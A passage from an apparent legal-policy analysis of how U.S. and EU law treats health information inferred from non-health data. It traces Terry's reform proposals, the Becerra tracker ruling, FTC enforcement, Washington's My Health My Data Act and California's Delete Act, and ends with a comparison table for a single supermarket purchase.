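Terry distrusts remedies that give patients control over their data. The sickest people have the most data to manage and the least time and energy to do it. Control also makes it easier for others to pressure patients into sharing their data. Once a job applicant can download a complete medical history with one click, a recruiter can hint that the applicant should share it, and the applicant can no longer say that it would be too much trouble.

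This is a serious objection to a law that only requires consent to collection. It is weaker against a law that bans some collection outright, because a recruiter cannot ask for a file that nobody was allowed to compile. Terry does not say in the draft which kind of law he wants. He refers to a right to authorise access, which suggests consent, but only an outright ban would reliably keep the data used to build proxies out of circulation.

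Use rules, however, are hard to enforce. Pasquale imagines an employer who wants to avoid people with diabetes. The employer might label an applicant as diabetic, as part of a "diabetic-focused household" (a category that one broker sells), as concerned about diabetes, or as having a demanding home life. A ban on the first label would be easy to write but also easy to evade, and enforcing a ban on all four would require extensive audits of company records, which businesses would resist. Pasquale still wants such audits, and would also make brokers and their customers document where they get data and where they send it.

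A use rule can fail to cover marketing, as another of his cases shows. A woman searched online for information about several diseases, including multiple sclerosis, and gave her name on a registration form. A marketing company obtained the data and sold them to a support network owned by two drug companies. She had no reason to suspect this until she was invited to an event for people with multiple sclerosis. A ban on using health data in hiring, banking or insurance would not have stopped the invitation, but a limit on collecting or passing on her searches could have. If a life insurer had already acquired the data, though, only a use rule would have kept the data from affecting her premium.

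### How Terry's position developed

Terry had called for limits on data collection before he wrote the proxies article. In his 2012 essay, he rejected an exhaustive overhaul of HIPAA and recommended gradual change, borrowing from recent privacy proposals by the White House and the FTC. He wanted the government to put "real limits" on the collection and processing of personal information, not just health data. He also thought responsible researchers should be able to ask patients for their information, but that the law gave patients no coherent way to decide. In the 2013 draft, he kept the limits on collection but presented them as more urgent, because companies could now use proxies to get around HIPAA altogether.

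By 2016 Terry had become more pessimistic about legislation. In his chapter on regulatory arbitrage, he reviewed the proposed reforms and concluded that the FTC's existing powers remained the main defence against abuses of big data, though he did not think those powers were enough. He and Bach later described the agency's authority as broad but "thin".

The 2017 article replaces the single broad law proposed in 2013 with a hybrid. HIPAA would continue to govern data within health care, and targeted upstream and point-of-use rules would protect health data elsewhere. The hybrid includes Pasquale's main proposal and leaves room for researchers to use hospital data, as Evans wants. It also requires deciding which data outside health care are health data, which the broad law would have avoided. Terry called reform of this kind "currently even politically impossible".

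The article also separates problems that the proxies argument had combined. According to its abstract, reprinted in *Apps, Privacy and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2016), regulatory disruption is a lasting mismatch between a strictly regulated area and a lightly regulated one, and arbitrage occurs when a business deliberately exploits that mismatch. Terry accuses data brokers of arbitrage but treats health apps as a case of disruption. The difference could matter for the remedy, since an app company that never set out to avoid HIPAA may need clearer rules more than punishment.

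Terry's 2021 essay for HIPAA's twenty-fifth anniversary describes a law that has lagged behind technology since it was passed. In 2023 he and Bach explained why the health department could not close the gap by itself. When the department applied HIPAA's rules directly to hospitals' contractors, it relied on specific authority that Congress had granted in 2009. Bach and Terry infer that it would need similar authority to regulate app companies or data brokers.

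Bach and Terry therefore returned to proposing a broad federal law and supported the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. But abortion prosecutions had created a new danger, which the remedy in the proxies article was not designed to address. Although the bill would have restrained companies, prosecutors could still have obtained data with a subpoena or warrant. So they also proposed barring the use of reproductive health records against a patient unless a court had first weighed the public interest against the harm to the patient and her treatment. They took this from the federal rules on addiction treatment records.

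They also asked doctors and hospitals to collect less reproductive information and keep it for less time, which they admit would be a "sea change" for health care. Terry's 2017 plan applied upstream rules to data outside medicine, but now he wanted restraint inside it too. If a doctor leaves a past abortion out of the chart, prosecutors will find less there, but the patient's next doctor will also have less information.

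## How the law has treated inferred health data

Congress has not passed the broad limits on collection that Terry called for in 2013, and regulators and states have used narrower tools. The federal health department tried to apply HIPAA to some inferences, but a court stopped it. The FTC has pursued individual companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Washington State defined health data to include inferences, and California lets residents order data brokers to delete the files kept on them.

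### Stretching HIPAA

Many hospital websites contain trackers, pieces of code that send information about visitors to outside companies. A tracker may send the visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, along with the page the visitor opened. In December 2022 HHS told hospitals in a bulletin that this combination could be protected health information, even on a page that requires no login. If so, a hospital could not pass it to a tracking company for marketing without the visitor's permission.

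After hospital groups sued, HHS revised the bulletin in March 2024 so that whether tracker data was protected depended on the reason for the visit. In HHS's example, a tracker on a hospital's cancer services page sends no protected information about a student researching a term paper, but it does if a person with a brain tumour opens the same page to seek a second opinion. The tracker sends the same data about both, so the hospital cannot tell them apart.

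In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for the hospitals. Under HIPAA, information counts as identifiable health information only if it relates to a person's health, care or payment for care, and also identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis for identifying them. Judge Mark Pittman held that an IP address combined with a visit to a public web page about health meets neither requirement.

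On the first test, Pittman accepted the hospitals' argument that someone who opens a page about dialysis appointments might be a researcher, a hospital employee or a patient's relative. HHS answered that it was common sense that some visitors are looking for their own care. Pittman agreed, and said he wouldn't have disagreed with "most". But Congress wrote "relates to", not "may relate to", and used "reasonable basis" only in the test about identity. On this reading, even a very probable inference about someone's health is not enough.

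His reasoning on the second test is weaker. He held that the data could not identify a person's condition unless someone knew why the person had visited. But the second test requires only that the information can identify the person, which an IP address sometimes can. This did not affect the outcome, since information that fails either test falls outside the statute's definition.

The ruling makes it harder to bring proxies under HIPAA, because most proxies are only probable inferences. It leaves protection in place for predictions that a hospital makes about its own patients, such as Parkland's readmission scores, which plainly relate to those patients' care. Pittman cancelled only the disputed part of the bulletin. HHS still applies HIPAA to trackers on patient portals and on public pages where people book appointments or enter symptoms.

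HHS appealed in August 2024 but dropped the appeal within weeks (Healthcare Dive, 2024). In July 2026 the HHS website still described the department as "evaluating its next steps". Hospitals also face private lawsuits under wiretapping laws over the same trackers. In *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected these lawsuits to continue despite the ruling.

If HHS had won, little would have changed for the companies that worry Terry most, because the bulletin applied only to covered entities and their contractors. A supermarket could have kept tracking visitors to its own pages about diabetes.

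### Policing unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC can act against most businesses, including those outside health care. In May 2014, less than two months before Terry presented his article at the FTC, the agency published a report on data brokers. The FTC (2014) studied nine brokers and found "a fundamental lack of transparency". Fierce Healthcare reported in *Consumer health data needs better protection, FTC says* that the brokers combined data from different sources to make inferences about people, including about pregnancy and diabetes.

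The FTC asked Congress to require data brokers to tell people that they draw inferences and where they get their data. According to a summary on infoDOCKET, a library news site, it also wanted retailers to get express consent before collecting health information and sharing it with brokers. This proposal resembles the upstream protection Terry wanted, and it would have placed the duty on the retailer that first gets the data. But it would not have settled whether a record of someone buying cotton balls counts as health information.

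EPIC's *FTC Report on Data Brokers Fails to Address Consumer Privacy Concerns* (2014) called the proposed legislation modest and criticized the FTC for not addressing the profiling and "scoring" of consumers. Senators Jay Rockefeller and Ed Markey had already introduced a bill to regulate brokers, but it did not become law. The FTC's report imposed no duties, so the agency had to keep relying on its existing powers.

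The agency used them in February 2023 against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. It accused GoodRx of sharing users' health information with other companies without properly disclosing this or getting consent. It also enforced the Health Breach Notification Rule for the first time. As WilmerHale explains in *FTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Against GoodRx* (2023), the rule requires companies that offer personal health records to notify users and the FTC of certain breaches. The FTC treated the unauthorised sharing as a breach, although nobody had hacked the company.

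GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million for violating the Health Breach Notification Rule. The FTC's order permanently bans it from sharing health information for advertising and requires consent for other sharing. GoodRx also had to tell the companies that received the data to delete it, according to Compliance Chief 360's *GoodRx Gets First FTC Action for Health Breach Notification Rule Violations*. The case is important for patient-curated data, but it involved little inference, because what someone does on a drug discount service is already close to a medical record.

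The FTC's case against X-Mode Social, a location data broker, comes closer to Terry's concern. In January 2024 the agency announced a settlement with X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic. It alleged that the company sold phone locations precise enough to show visits to medical clinics, and that the company prepared a list for a clinical research company of people who had visited certain kinds of doctors' offices around Columbus, Ohio. The order banned X-Mode and Outlogic from selling or sharing data about sensitive locations, including medical facilities. It also required them to delete their old location data and any products made from it, unless they got consent or made the data no longer identifiable or sensitive.

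The X-Mode order shows that the FTC can act on an inference without first proving that it is health data under some statute. The agency must show either that a company misled people or that it caused them substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. But the FTC must proceed against one company at a time, and each order binds only that company. If a retailer truthfully described its pregnancy predictions in its privacy policy, the agency would struggle to prove deception and would have to prove injury instead, which would be difficult if the retailer only sent coupons. A shopper could not sue under the FTC Act herself, because only the FTC can enforce it.

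### Defining the data, whoever holds them

The *Washington My Health My Data Act*, which the governor signed in April 2023, comes closest to addressing Terry's argument directly. It covers "consumer health data", meaning personal information that is linkable to a consumer and identifies their past, present or future health. This includes information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" when a business processes it to associate a person with health data. The statute's examples are "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data by any means", including machine learning.

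The words "proxy" and "emergent" in Washington's statute match the vocabulary of Terry and Marks, though that does not show that either influenced the drafters. The statute's concept is narrower than Terry's because ordinary data become health data only when a business uses them to learn about someone's health. Terry calls data medically inflected because of what a buyer could learn from them, even if nobody has tried yet.

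The Washington State Attorney General's Office says in *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025) that a record of someone buying toilet paper or deodorant is ordinarily not health data. But a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" is, even if the retailer calculated it from purchases of toiletries. The office treats the purchase of a non-prescription medicine as health data only if the business infers something about the customer's health from it.

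This approach does not regulate an ordinary minivan purchase, but it still limits the collection of health data. The statute defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a retailer collects health data when it calculates a pregnancy score. It needs the customer's consent for a specified purpose, unless it needs the data to provide something she has requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the retailer needs separate consent to share the score.

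Selling health data is harder still. The seller needs each person's signed authorisation, which must name the buyer, describe the data and explain what the buyer will do with them. The authorisation expires after a year, and a business cannot require customers to sign it in order to get goods or services. These rules effectively ban most brokers from selling health data. If everyone on the broker's list in the earlier example lived in Washington, the broker would need 11,400 signatures.

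The Act also forbids anyone to draw a virtual boundary around a health care facility to track patients, collect their health data or send them related advertisements. This ban would cover the campaign aimed at "abortion-minded women" if someone repeated it in Washington.

But the Act leaves most of the laundered-data route open. It exempts medical information de-identified under HIPAA's standard, so analysts can still look for patterns in it, though applying those patterns to a named shopper would require her consent. The Act also exempts personal information covered by federal credit reporting and financial privacy laws, and it does not protect people acting as employees.

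Both the attorney general and private individuals can enforce the Act through the state's consumer protection law. Individuals don't have to wait for a regulator to act, but they must first find out about the inference. Consumers can ask a business what health data it holds about them and who has received it, though this helps more with a familiar shop than with a broker they have never heard of.

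A Washington resident filed the first private suit, *Maxwell v. Amazon.com*, in federal court in Seattle in February 2025, alleging that Amazon had collected location data without valid consent through its code in other companies' phone apps. The suit mainly concerns location, so it does not directly test the clause on proxies. A court would have to interpret that clause if, for example, a customer sued a supermarket over a pregnancy score and the supermarket said it had predicted only an interest in baby products.

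Other states have been less willing to go this far. Virginia amended its consumer protection law in 2025 to prohibit businesses from obtaining or selling reproductive or sexual health information without consent. The amendment covers such information even when it is inferred from non-health data, but it would not cover a "diabetic" tag. New York's legislature passed a broader health privacy bill in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December.

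### Acting on brokers directly

California's Delete Act regulates data brokers whether or not their data concern health. A broker must register with the state every January and pay a fee, now $6,000. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), to tell every registered broker to delete their data. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which goes by CalPrivacy, runs the platform and enforces the Act. Its *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) counted more than 600 active brokers.

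Data brokers had to begin processing deletion requests on 1 August 2026. At least once every 45 days, a broker downloads a list of scrambled identifiers, such as email addresses, for people who have asked for deletion. It scrambles the identifiers in its own files the same way and looks for matches. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* (2026) makes clear that the broker must delete inferences as well as the data behind them, so if it deletes a man's record of buying test strips, it must also delete the tag "diabetic".

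Deletion also has some lasting effect. A broker that acquires the person's data again must delete it in the next cycle and may not sell or share new information about that person, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* reports fines of $200 per person per day for brokers that ignore requests.

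Datamasters, a Texas company, resold lists of people grouped by health condition. The California Privacy Protection Agency's order, *In the Matter of Rickenbacher Data LLC* (2025), reproduces some of the company's price lists and counts. Datamasters offered postal addresses for 435,245 people under "Alzheimer's", 133,142 under "Addiction" and 30,579 under "Bad Breath". Prices started at $40 per thousand names. The company also advertised 3,370 models for predicting what people would buy, in categories that included "Health Purchase Patterns".

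Datamasters first told investigators that it did no business in California, but they pointed to a spreadsheet on its website that described records of more than 200,000 students in the state. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $45,000, delete its data on Californians and stop selling it, though it could keep selling the names of people in other states. Its offence was failing to register on time. The order does not find that selling an Alzheimer's list was illegal in itself, or explain how anyone determined that the people on the list had Alzheimer's.

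CalPrivacy has also begun to enforce the Delete Act together with the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. In August 2026 it fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, $116,490 for registering late and for requiring people to provide part of their Social Security numbers to opt out of sales. LocateSmarter's data sometimes included inferences, such as whether a person was "litigious", and CalPrivacy (2026) noted that California law protects inferences as personal information. In September CalPrivacy fined SalesIntel Research, a Virginia broker, $36,400 for registering late. CalPrivacy (2026) warned that brokers now face a higher risk of enforcement because deletions have begun.

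Deletion protects only people who ask for it. About 450,000 Californians, just over 1% of the state's population, had done so by around August 2026, according to Manatt. The platform does not cover data that a business gathers from its own customers, so a supermarket can keep its purchase records and the scores it calculates from them unless a customer asks it separately. The Act also exempts much of the data covered by federal laws on credit, finance and health, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner explains in *California's Delete Act* (2023).

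In California, unlike in Washington, brokers may hold and sell the data until someone objects. This gives the sick people Terry worries about weak control, though sending one request to 600 brokers takes far less work than sending 600 separate requests.

### Federal bills and the European Union

Federal proposals have continued since the broker bill of 2014 and the general privacy bill that Bach and Terry supported. In November 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy, who then chaired the Senate's health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act. It would have HHS write privacy and security rules, similar to HIPAA's, for health data held by companies that HIPAA does not cover, such as makers of apps and wearable devices. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. The definition of health information is critical in any such bill. If Congress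 reused HIPAA's phrase "relates to", companies could cite the Texas ruling to argue that their inferences do not count as health information.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers supermarkets as well as hospitals, and it prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. The case concerned the publication of a partner's name, from which readers could infer a person's sexual orientation. In October 2024 the court ruled in *Lindenapotheke* that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription and the customer might be buying for someone else. Pittman's reasoning was almost the reverse, since the possibility that a visitor was acting for a relative helped to defeat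 HHS. However, *Lindenapotheke* concerned medicines, and it does not settle whether a receipt for lotion is health data before anyone has analysed it.

### One purchase under each law

Suppose a woman uses a loyalty card to buy unscented lotion, mineral supplements and cotton balls at a supermarket that has no pharmacy. The supermarket keeps the receipt, calculates that she is probably pregnant and sells this prediction to a data broker. The table shows how each law would apply if she lived where it was in force.

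| Law | Receipt | Supermarket's prediction | Broker's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| FTC's general powers | Only if the practice is unfair or deceptive | Only if the practice is unfair or deceptive | Only if the practice is unfair or deceptive |
| Washington's Act | Ordinarily not health data | Needs her consent, unless necessary for something she requested | Sale needs her signed authorisation |
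| California's deletion platform | Not covered | Not covered | Broker must delete it if she asks, unless an exemption applies |
| EU law | Covered as personal data; status as health data uncertain | Probably health data, needing explicit consent or another exception | Probably health data, needing explicit consent or another exception |

If she had bought prescription drugs from the supermarket's pharmacy instead, HIPAA would protect the pharmacy's record. If she had typed the same shopping list into a pregnancy app that qualified as a personal health record, and the app had shared the list without her permission, the FTC could use its breach notification rule.

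The supermarket could also sell the shopper's receipt to a data broker without making any prediction. In Washington it would ordinarily not need her authorisation, because the receipt is not yet health data. The broker would need her consent before inferring that she was pregnant, but she would be unlikely to find out if it did so without asking. In California she could have the broker delete both the receipt and the inference without knowing that either existed.
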